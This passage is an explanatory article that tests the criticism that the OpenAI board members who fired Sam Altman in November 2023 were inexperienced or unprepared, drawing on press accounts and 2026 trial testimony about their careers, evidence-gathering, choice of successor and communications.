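# The claim that OpenAI's 2023 board members were inexperienced or unqualified

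## OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

The claim that OpenAI's 2023 board members were inexperienced or unqualified is a criticism of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, chief executive of the company behind ChatGPT, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. Critics aimed it mainly at Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Some said the two lacked the careers or board service that such a post requires. Others said the board acted without a legal plan, a communications plan or a settled successor. The reversal of the firing does not by itself prove either charge, and judging them requires understanding the purpose of this unusual board.

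### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they thought a charity could raise. So they set up a company under the nonprofit, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake.

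The terms were meant to keep the investors from taking over. When OpenAI announced the company, it explained that investors could earn only a capped return (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for the first round was 100 times the sum invested, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at once, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost money as a result. Under the company's later operating agreement, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's more recent restructuring, the mission and the Charter similarly "take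 precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. OpenAI's investors could do neither. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, but Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that Microsoft could not tell OpenAI what to do, because the directors owed their duty to "humanity" and not to any owner. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the same week, reported that a majority of directors could add or remove board members and that the board was "answerable only to itself". The bylaws let a majority remove a director by written consent, without a formal meeting or advance warning.

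On paper, the board had wide powers, including deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. In practice, it exercised most of them through the chief executive, Altman, whom it supervised and could replace if it lost confidence in him. Altman described this as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, argues that directors who assessed whether Altman was running the company for its nonprofit purposes were carrying out their fiduciary duty, the legal duty of people who manage something on behalf of others.

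So a lot depended on the judgement of a few people. No shareholder vote could correct their mistakes, which is a large part of why their qualifications mattered to outsiders.

### The six directors

At the start of November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president of the company and chairman of the board.
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist.
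- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, meaning the company did not employ them. They also held no equity in it.

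The board had six members in November 2023, down from nine at the start of the year. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reproduces a tax filing that names ten people who served at some point in 2021. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, left that autumn at about the time Toner joined, and Loeber infers that he chose her for his seat. Three of the remaining nine left in the first half of 2023, and the board did not replace them before November.

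The best known of the three departing directors was Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn. He announced in March that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he had co-founded Inflection AI, the maker of a rival chatbot. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cites people familiar with the situation who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to go and was adamant about it, and that Hoffman was privately unhappy. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist close to Musk, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, also left.

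The three departures in 2023 cut the board from nine members to six, which lowered a majority from five votes to four. If Altman and Brockman would not vote against themselves, the other four directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could remove the chief executive, but only if they all agreed. Before the departures, the same four would have needed a fifth vote.

The departures also gave critics their first argument. The Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reposts an article citing a venture capitalist who thought the board lacked much traditional governance after Hoffman left. That is a complaint about the board's composition, and Toner and McCauley had not caused the change in it. If Semafor's sources are right, Altman was partly responsible for it.

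### The five days

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. Shortly afterwards, Brockman learned in a separate call that he had lost his own seat. O'Brien (2023) reported this sequence the next morning in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, based on Brockman's account on X. The board explained its decision publicly in one sentence, without giving an example. After a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in exercising its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023).

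Altman disputes the charge. Under oath in 2026 he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and that he felt bad about misunderstandings. Toner has said that the decision concerned the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company". The advocacy group Public Citizen later quoted those words in a letter to California's attorney general.

The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said they expected a seamless transition while they searched for a permanent chief executive. They also expected Brockman to stay on as president, reporting to her, but he resigned within hours. Microsoft said that day that it remained committed to Murati and her team.

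On Saturday 18 November, investors began pressing for Altman's return. The press reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days before, was by then working to reinstate Altman. The directors replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

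**Monday 20 November.** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI's staff published the employee letter, in which they threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. In the end, 745 of about 770 employees signed. Sutskever, who also signed, publicly apologised for his part in the firing. That left three of the four directors who had fired Altman still supporting the decision.

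On **Tuesday 21 November**, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board (some accounts date his return to the 22nd). The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. D'Angelo kept his seat. A week later, MacLellan (2023) criticized the new board in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*.

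Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever was still with the company in March 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported on the next round of board appointments. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back immediately. Altman agreed to an inquiry into the events, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out, and he rejoined the board when the inquiry ended in March 2024.

OpenAI has since changed its structure but kept a modified form of nonprofit control. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the shares and appoints the company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eleven members of the foundation's board, including D'Angelo, the only one of the four who fired Altman to have stayed.

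### Experience and preparation

What people mean when they call the 2023 board unqualified varies, and two different charges tend to run together.

The claim about experience is that the directors, chiefly Toner and McCauley, lacked the careers or board service that their role required. What they had done before November 2023 can largely be established from their records, but whether it was enough depends on what the role was. An investor who wants a board to protect an $80 billion company will look for people who have run large businesses, while a charity that wants a board to oversee the safe development of AGI may look for other things as well. OpenAI's founding documents put the mission ahead of the business.

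The claim about preparation is that the board fired Altman without an adequate legal, communications or succession plan. It concerns the directors' conduct over a few weeks in autumn 2023. It also covers more people, because D'Angelo, who ran a technology company, and Sutskever, who had helped found OpenAI, voted for the firing too.

The directors' inexperience and their handling of the dismissal need separate judgements. A director with decades on corporate boards can dismiss a chief executive without securing a successor, and a first-time director can prepare carefully and still lose if the staff and the main investor oppose her. Neither claim establishes whether the directors were right about Altman. A novice can be right that a chief executive is keeping things from her, and a badly planned dismissal may still have had good grounds. Whether Altman was candid depends on what he told the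 board and what he left out.

### Musk v. Altman

Much of the sworn evidence on these points comes from a lawsuit over a separate issue, which Musk filed against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, alleged that they had betrayed the company's charitable purpose and enriched themselves, which they denied. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the jury heard testimony from Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati about Altman's honesty and the events around the firing.

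Musk's lawyers used that testimony to attack Altman's credibility. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, Altman rejected their characterisation of it under cross-examination, but acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" with the directors and said that he and they had disagreed sharply. The witnesses spoke under oath and faced questions from both sides, which gives their evidence more weight than the anonymous briefings of 2023. But the lawyers chose their questions to help or hurt Altman, and had little reason to explore how well the directors had done their own jobs.

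On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

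The jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI was not asked whether Toner and McCauley were fit to be directors, or whether the board had planned the firing well. The jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form and did not reach the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) reported. They also left open whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach and whether Musk's own conduct should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Had they reached the allegations, they would have ruled on Musk's donations and the growth of the for-profit company.

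## The claim that the directors lacked experience, tested against their records

The charge of inexperience began with people not knowing who some of the directors were. The day after the firing, Loeber described tech industry Twitter users asking "who on earth are Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner?" Over the following days, journalists, investors and governance specialists attacked the board, though much of their criticism had little to do with the directors' experience.

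### What the critics said

In CNN's *OpenAI CEO Fired Amidst Turmoil; Microsoft Hires Altman* (2023), a transcript from 20 November, the technology journalist Kara Swisher calls the board "incompetent" and says it has to step aside. Her reasons are that hundreds of staff were threatening to leave and that the directors had more or less called Altman a liar without saying what he had lied about. She does not mention the directors' careers. On X she wrote that "a clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". Marcus quotes and attacks this post in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*.

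Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thought Swisher was too close to Altman to judge the dispute. Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart* makes the same criticism and cites her memoir, in which she wrote that she had known and liked Altman since 2005. Her ties to Altman are a reason to discount her confidence that the directors had no real case against him, but many people without such ties shared her complaint that the directors failed to explain themselves.

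Professional writers on boards made the claim about experience more clearly. On 20 November, MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, called the board "fairly small and inexperienced" and noted that it "lacked heavy hitters" after Musk and Hoffman had left. She quoted Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who has sat on more than 25 boards, as saying that companies do better with a larger board and a mix of experience. Yoler did not assess any of OpenAI's directors.

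Glass Lewis' *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), published the next day, gives the most careful version of the criticism. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, described the board as "narrow-but-deep", a group of computer scientists, start-up founders and philanthropists who knew a lot about the risks of new technology. It thought such a board made sense for a research charity but seemed too narrow for the business OpenAI had become since the release of ChatGPT.

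*OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, from the business school INSEAD, also found "limited experience and diversity" and too few corporate heavyweights to manage the relationship with Microsoft. But it argued that the board was "set up to fail" by whoever chose its members and its mission, probably Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. If so, Altman helped choose the board that fired him. The article added that the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit but ended up overseeing one with a company inside it. That is true of D'Angelo and McCauley, who joined in 2018, but Toner joined two years after OpenAI set up the company.

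Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, objected to the directors' ideology rather than their experience. He wrote that their "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed the benefits of AI, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and many of its members worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Khosla would presumably have also objected to a director who held the same beliefs and had thirty years of experience on corporate boards. After leaving the board, Toner responded on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

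Loeber worried about Toner and McCauley's independence because both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that he said got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism. He called GovAI "highly ideological" and thought the connection made their votes too predictable. A reader commented that it was not that simple. Even if Loeber was right, directors whose views are too alike can still be competent.

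### The four directors' careers

Sutskever, the scientist on the board, has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Toronto and worked as an AI researcher at Google before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. According to Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*, in 2023 he also co-led Superalignment, a project that used a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to work out how to keep much more capable AI systems from harming people. OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 lists him as a director, so he had served for about six years when he voted to fire Altman.

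D'Angelo studied computer science at Caltech and was chief technology officer of Facebook. In 2009 he co-founded Quora, which he was still running in 2023. He joined OpenAI's board in April 2018. He also sat on the board of Asana, a publicly traded software company, so at least one of the four had experience on an ordinary corporate board.

McCauley joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered her testimony in Musk v. Altman and described her as a technology entrepreneur and AI educator. She had served for five years by the time of the firing, and had joined before OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

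Accounts of the rest of her career differ. In November 2023 both Fox Business and MacLellan described her as the current chief executive of GeoSim Systems, a company that makes 3D models of cities. Forbes reported on the day of the firing that she had left that post in 2022 and since started work at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. On either account, she had run a technology company. Fox Business also credited her with a degree in electrical engineering from Stanford and a master's in robotics from Carnegie Mellon, without giving a source. Forbes listed her as a board member of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. She therefore had experience as a chief executive and board member elsewhere, though not at a business on OpenAI's scale.

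The claim fits Toner best. She was 31, had never run a company, and had been a director for a little over two years. She had studied chemical engineering in Melbourne and later took a master's in security studies at Georgetown. Between the two degrees, she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and studied China's AI industry as a research affiliate at GovAI. She joined Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in January 2019 and OpenAI's board in September 2021. Fox Business's profile of her mentions no other board. She had worked on AI policy for at least four years before becoming a director, and that was evidently the reason to appoint her.

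How Toner got her seat is a separate question from whether she was qualified. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen Toner for his seat. A reader replied that the arrangement with Open Philanthropy had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could nominate her but not appoint her. The reader seems to be right, since the bylaws gave a majority of the board the power to add directors. Still, outsiders might understandably ask whether OpenAI had looked for candidates beyond Open Philanthropy's circle.

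### Why the criticism fell on Toner and McCauley

D'Angelo had run a company, and he voted the same way as the two women. If the firing showed that the directors behind it were unqualified, that included him. Loeber criticised him quite severely, but over a conflict of interest. Quora was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that relied partly on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them, and Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he started working on it.

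The board and Altman negotiated which directors would stay, so the fact that D'Angelo kept his seat doesn't show that he was more qualified than those who left. Sutskever, who had helped found OpenAI and led its research, lost his seat in the same deal.

A simpler explanation is that people in Silicon Valley already knew D'Angelo but had to look up Toner and McCauley. They found a policy researcher and the head of a little-known company, both with ties to effective altruism. Some of the coverage was also dismissive of McCauley for reasons unrelated to her work. On a podcast from the start-up studio Superset, recorded on 27 November 2023, two technology founders objected to the press introducing her as the wife of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. "She's her own thing", one of them said. It is hard to establish how much sexism contributed, but the governance specialists mostly criticised the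 board as a group rather than the two women in particular.

### What the job required

Whether these careers were adequate depends on what the directors' job was. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had also run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees, explained the role of a nonprofit board to the jury in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case by then.

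According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer said that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee its managers rather than manage it themselves. One of their most important responsibilities is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and it is appropriate to dismiss him if they determine that he is not advancing the mission.

Schizer also told the jury that OpenAI had departed from the customary practices of nonprofits. That opinion deserves some caution because of who paid for it and because it depended on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. His outline of what a board does is much less controversial. OpenAI's lawyer spent little time on it during cross-examination and pressed him instead about knowing nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

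This reply helps the directors' critics more than their defenders. If a board's duties are the same whatever the organisation makes, then knowing a lot about AI policy does not by itself prepare someone for them. Within a week, OpenAI's directors had to deal with big partners, employee issues, conflicts of interest and the board's relationship with the chief executive. Yoler also argued in 2023 that every board has to deal with these issues and that none of them takes specialist knowledge of the industry.

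But specialist knowledge was relevant to a board whose mission was the safety of AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI when the board fired Altman and was later on a team that prepared for the risks of AGI, testified on the same day as Schizer. She had been concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. Musk's side called her too, and she had left OpenAI over its direction. But unlike most of the people who called the directors unqualified, she had done the kind of work that the board was supposed to oversee.

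Others had quite different ideas of the ideal board. In *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, Chavez wanted specialists in data ethics, the philosophy of mind, neuroscience and political strategy, along with a computer scientist who could work across disciplines, but did not list a career running large companies as a qualification.

Glass Lewis's assessment was about right. Between them, the four directors knew AI research, AI policy and start-ups. They had little experience with large companies, and the board had three empty seats it could have filled with people who did. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* points out that the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests and had arguably tilted away from the corporate side by November 2023. A reader's comment under Loeber's timeline, citing newspaper reports, attributes the vacancies to a stalemate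 over candidates. Altman and Brockman were on the board throughout that period, so all six directors shared responsibility for the failure to recruit, and it is unfair to blame Toner and McCauley in particular.

### The replacement directors

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had much more conventional credentials. Taylor had been co-CEO of Salesforce and chair of Twitter's board, and Summers had been US Treasury secretary. Taylor announced that the new board would work on "building out a qualified and diverse board", which commented at least indirectly on the old one.

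Specialists criticized this board as well, telling MacLellan a week after Altman's return that it was too small, all male and short of important expertise. Greg Lau, who advises boards at the recruitment firm RSR Partners, expected Taylor and Summers to bring "a sense of order" but wanted directors who understood AI and the debate about its future, as Toner and Sutskever had. Patricia Lenkov, who runs another recruitment firm, wanted legal and cybersecurity knowledge and, even with such well-known directors, more governance experience.

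In March 2024 OpenAI added to its board Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of Instacart. The company emphasised their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with regulators. The appointments met several of the specialists' requests, including for expertise in law and nonprofit management. They did little to address Campbell's worry, since none of the three had made a career in AI safety.

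Messages from the days after the firing give some idea of how candidates were judged. GeekWire reported from the trial that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella for his views on possible directors. Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and to Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had served on Amazon's board. Both had the experience that critics found missing in 2023, but he objected to their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. He also suggested Desmond-Hellmann, who later got a seat. Nadella said that the board was free to ignore him, and a large investor would naturally have opinions about directors. Even so, Altman and his main business partner were among those discussing who should supervise Altman, and they cared about more than a candidate's qualifications.

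### Attendance and familiarity with the company

A director with an excellent CV can still neglect the job, so the directors' engagement also matters. The main sworn evidence on their engagement is the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever where Toner and McCauley lived, how often they came to the office and how well they knew the company.

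His answers were vague. He saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings, but could not confirm that she had attended every one in person. He did not think Toner had attended them all in person either, and believed she lived in Washington at least part of the time. In 2023, before a conversation with Toner about Altman's management, he had interacted with her "not too frequently", and the same was true of McCauley. When Eddy asked how familiar the two were with OpenAI's operations, he said they "seemed to have some familiarity, but it's hard for me to assess". She then asked whether he had viewed them as experts in AI safety, but the lawyers began arguing about relevance and he never answered.

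This is weak evidence of neglect. Eddy asked about physical attendance, and a director who lives across the country can join a meeting by video. Sutskever said the meeting dates could be looked up, and attendance records would be far more reliable than his memory. Infrequent contact with one executive is also normal for a director who supervises a company from outside. Eddy's client had an interest in making the directors look remote, and Sutskever himself still held a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Elsewhere in the deposition, he did say that the board was inexperienced "in board matters", but he was explaining why the firing was rushed, and he had helped rush it.

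### Toner's paper on OpenAI and Anthropic

The best concrete example for Toner's critics is a paper she published in October 2023, a few weeks before the firing. *Decoding Intentions*, written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, discussed how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. One way is a costly signal, an action whose consequences would deter someone who was bluffing. The paper treated the delayed release of a chatbot by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, as such a signal. It also noted that OpenAI had drawn criticism over safety and ethics after launching ChatGPT and GPT-4, including over copyright and the working conditions of people who labelled its data.

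According to press reports from November 2023, Altman complained that Toner had criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and told her that the paper could cause problems because the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating how OpenAI used data. This concern is reasonable, because investigators might well give extra weight to criticism from one of a company's own directors.

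Toner reportedly defended the paper as academic work. On a podcast in May 2024, according to Marcus's transcript, she said that the press had "way overplayed" it and accused Altman of later lying to other directors to push her off the board. Altman has denied trying to deceive the board.

The paper is fair evidence of a lapse in Toner's judgement, though a fairly small one, and it has no bearing on McCauley. There is a good argument that a nonprofit director may criticise her own organisation in public, because her loyalty is to the mission, and protecting the company's image could work against that mission if the company is handling safety badly. OpenAI should also have expected Toner to publish on AI policy, since she was already a researcher in the field when it appointed her. But a director has ways of raising concerns that other researchers lack, so public criticism is not always wise.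 A more experienced director would probably have warned her colleagues before publication, or left the section on OpenAI to someone else.

Sutskever judged the article more harshly, testifying that he found it strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He could no longer recall what it had criticised, only that it had praised Anthropic. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported the idea, but within weeks he voted with her to fire Altman.

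## The claim that the board had no legal or communications plan

Before announcing Altman's firing, the directors had consulted lawyers, collected a long written case against him and chosen an interim successor. Some critics' claim that they had no legal or communications plan is therefore wrong if taken literally. But they prepared badly, mainly because they had not worked out how to explain the decision to the people who could reverse it.

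### Gathering the evidence

The board fired Altman suddenly, but the directors had been considering it for some time. Sutskever testified that he had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said on The TED AI Show podcast in 2024 that the directors were seriously discussing dismissing him by October 2023, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

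Sutskever had told the three independent directors about his concerns before he wrote anything down. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In response, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", which Altman denies. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

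He sent the Altman memo only to the independent directors, using disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

So the directors had much more material than their brief public explanation of the firing suggested. But a single colleague had put the memo together, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati.

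### Checking it

Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, spent part of the deposition questioning Sutskever about how little of the memo he had verified. The memo claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since said that it did not fire Altman. Sutskever also never asked Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's earlier career, and said that it "didn't occur to me".

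A more serious example concerned whether a safety board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's models, before release. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about this. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he admitted that he had only second-hand knowledge of whether Altman had supported or opposed the review.

He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". When she asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He thinks secondhand knowledge can be useful but should lead to further investigation.

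The directors did check some things themselves. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a book about OpenAI in 2025. In that account, Altman said a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found it had approved only one.

The directors also discussed Altman's reported claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When asked, McCauley told them this was "absolutely false", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a syndicated New York Times article based on interviews with more than 25 people. An OpenAI spokesperson said this differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

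Those checks gave the directors some first-hand reasons for distrust, but did not make up for their failure to put the allegations to Altman, who could have corrected mistakes or at least given his side. The directors feared he would use any warning to stop them, but they could have planned how to hear him after suspending him.

### Lawyers and public-relations advice

Toner said in the 2024 interview that the directors had told almost nobody about the firing in advance except their legal team. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's outside lawyer advised them to limit what they said publicly about it. Both accounts contradict the claim that the directors acted without lawyers.

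Much less is known about the quality of the advice. The New York Times did not name the lawyer, and it is unclear whether anyone advised the directors on how to investigate a chief executive or deal with a staff revolt. The lawyer also worked for OpenAI, whose interests soon diverged from those of the four directors. After the firing, an OpenAI lawyer told Toner that the decision might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic" in a Wall Street Journal interview, Fortune (2023) reported.

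It is unknown whether the directors had professional help with public relations. The New York Times account mentions no such help before 17 November or during the negotiations, and the directors' public statements show little sign of it.

### Choosing a successor

The directors voted on 16 November in a 15-minute video call. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that all four signed a document the same day that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They had chosen a successor but had not made sure that she would defend their decision.

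In Hagey's account, as thezvi summarises it, the directors were counting on Murati's support but asked her to take over without telling her why they were firing Altman. Toner testified that Murati told them she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimized the decision.

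Toner has a point. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had. But the directors had chosen Murati, and they should have found out before the vote whether she would support them publicly. Asking her would have carried less risk than asking most executives, since she had already brought her complaints to the people building the case.

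The directors also hoped Altman would cooperate. On the call in which they fired him, they urged him to support an interim chief executive. He said he would, but changed his mind within hours. Altman later testified that he had told them, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it", Lopatto reported from the courtroom for The Verge. The directors answered that it was too late to stop it.

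By the weekend the directors were improvising the succession, whatever they had planned on Thursday. On Saturday morning, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilise the company. That day Murati told the board that she could no longer be interim chief executive. While negotiating Altman's return, the directors looked for another interim leader in case the talks failed, and on Sunday they named Emmett Shear.

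### Warning Microsoft

Nobody on the board called Microsoft. Murati phoned Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, minutes before the announcement, and Scott had someone fetch Satya Nadella from a meeting. Fortune cited a report that Nadella found out one minute before the public did. That Monday, Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad".

Nadella first asked Murati for the board's reasons, but she had no answers. He then called D'Angelo and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said "No" and spoke in generalities. His answer may well have been honest, since the directors' case was about trust and they had not accused Altman of a crime. But it gave Nadella no reason to support them, and by Saturday he was backing Altman, confident that Altman had committed no malfeasance.

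Nadella repeated his complaint to the jury in May 2026, under questioning by Microsoft's lawyer. He said that, as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", he should have heard from a director beforehand, and that he could not get clear answers about the decision. It was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also suggested there may have been some "jealousies".

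Nadella had a large interest in the matter because Microsoft had an investment to protect, had offered Altman a job during the crisis and was a defendant in the lawsuit. "Amateur city" is therefore the opinion of a frustrated business partner, and his remark about jealousy seems to be speculation. His statement that nobody warned him is much stronger evidence because reporting from 2023 supports it.

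It is less obvious whether the board should have warned Nadella earlier. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no right to approve the firing, and Nadella might have told Altman. But once Altman knew, secrecy no longer justified leaving Murati to phone Nadella. D'Angelo could have been ready to call him at once with an explanation.

### Explaining the decision to staff

On Friday afternoon, the directors joined a call with about 15 executives, who were in a conference room at OpenAI's offices. The directors said that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. "This is a coup", one employee shouted. The executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account. The New York Times instead reports that the executives all threatened to leave unless the board resigned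 that night.

Time reported in December 2023, citing two people familiar with the directors' thinking, that they had expected pressure from investors and the media but misjudged the reaction inside OpenAI. Senior leaders had brought them complaints about Altman, so they had reason to expect a different response from the executive team. But people who complain in private about a powerful boss may not want to repeat their complaints in front of colleagues, and the directors apparently had no plan for that.

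At the same meeting, Kwon accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties and told them, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Two people with knowledge of the meeting described the exchange to the New York Times.

Sutskever confirmed the substance of it under oath. He recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He testified that Toner said something to the effect that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

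Toner's critics took the remark to mean that she didn't care whether the company survived. That weekend, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Toner, however, told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was meant "to strengthen OpenAI", and she defended the idea that even the company's destruction might fit its mission.

Toner's remark is a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, which put the mission ahead of the business. Sutskever agreed that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. The remark was still a bad communication mistake, because the executives were worried about losing the company they had built, and she answered with a point of principle that made the board sound willing to let that happen.

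### The reasons for secrecy and silence

The directors had three main reasons for saying so little, and they cover different periods.

The fear that Altman would block the vote explains the board's secrecy before noon on 17 November. Sutskever gave this reason under oath, and the New York Times reported that the directors worried Altman would marshal his network against them. The events of the weekend suggest the fear was realistic. But it can't explain why the board stayed silent after Altman knew. If anything, directors who expected him to fight back had more reason to have a detailed statement ready for when he did.

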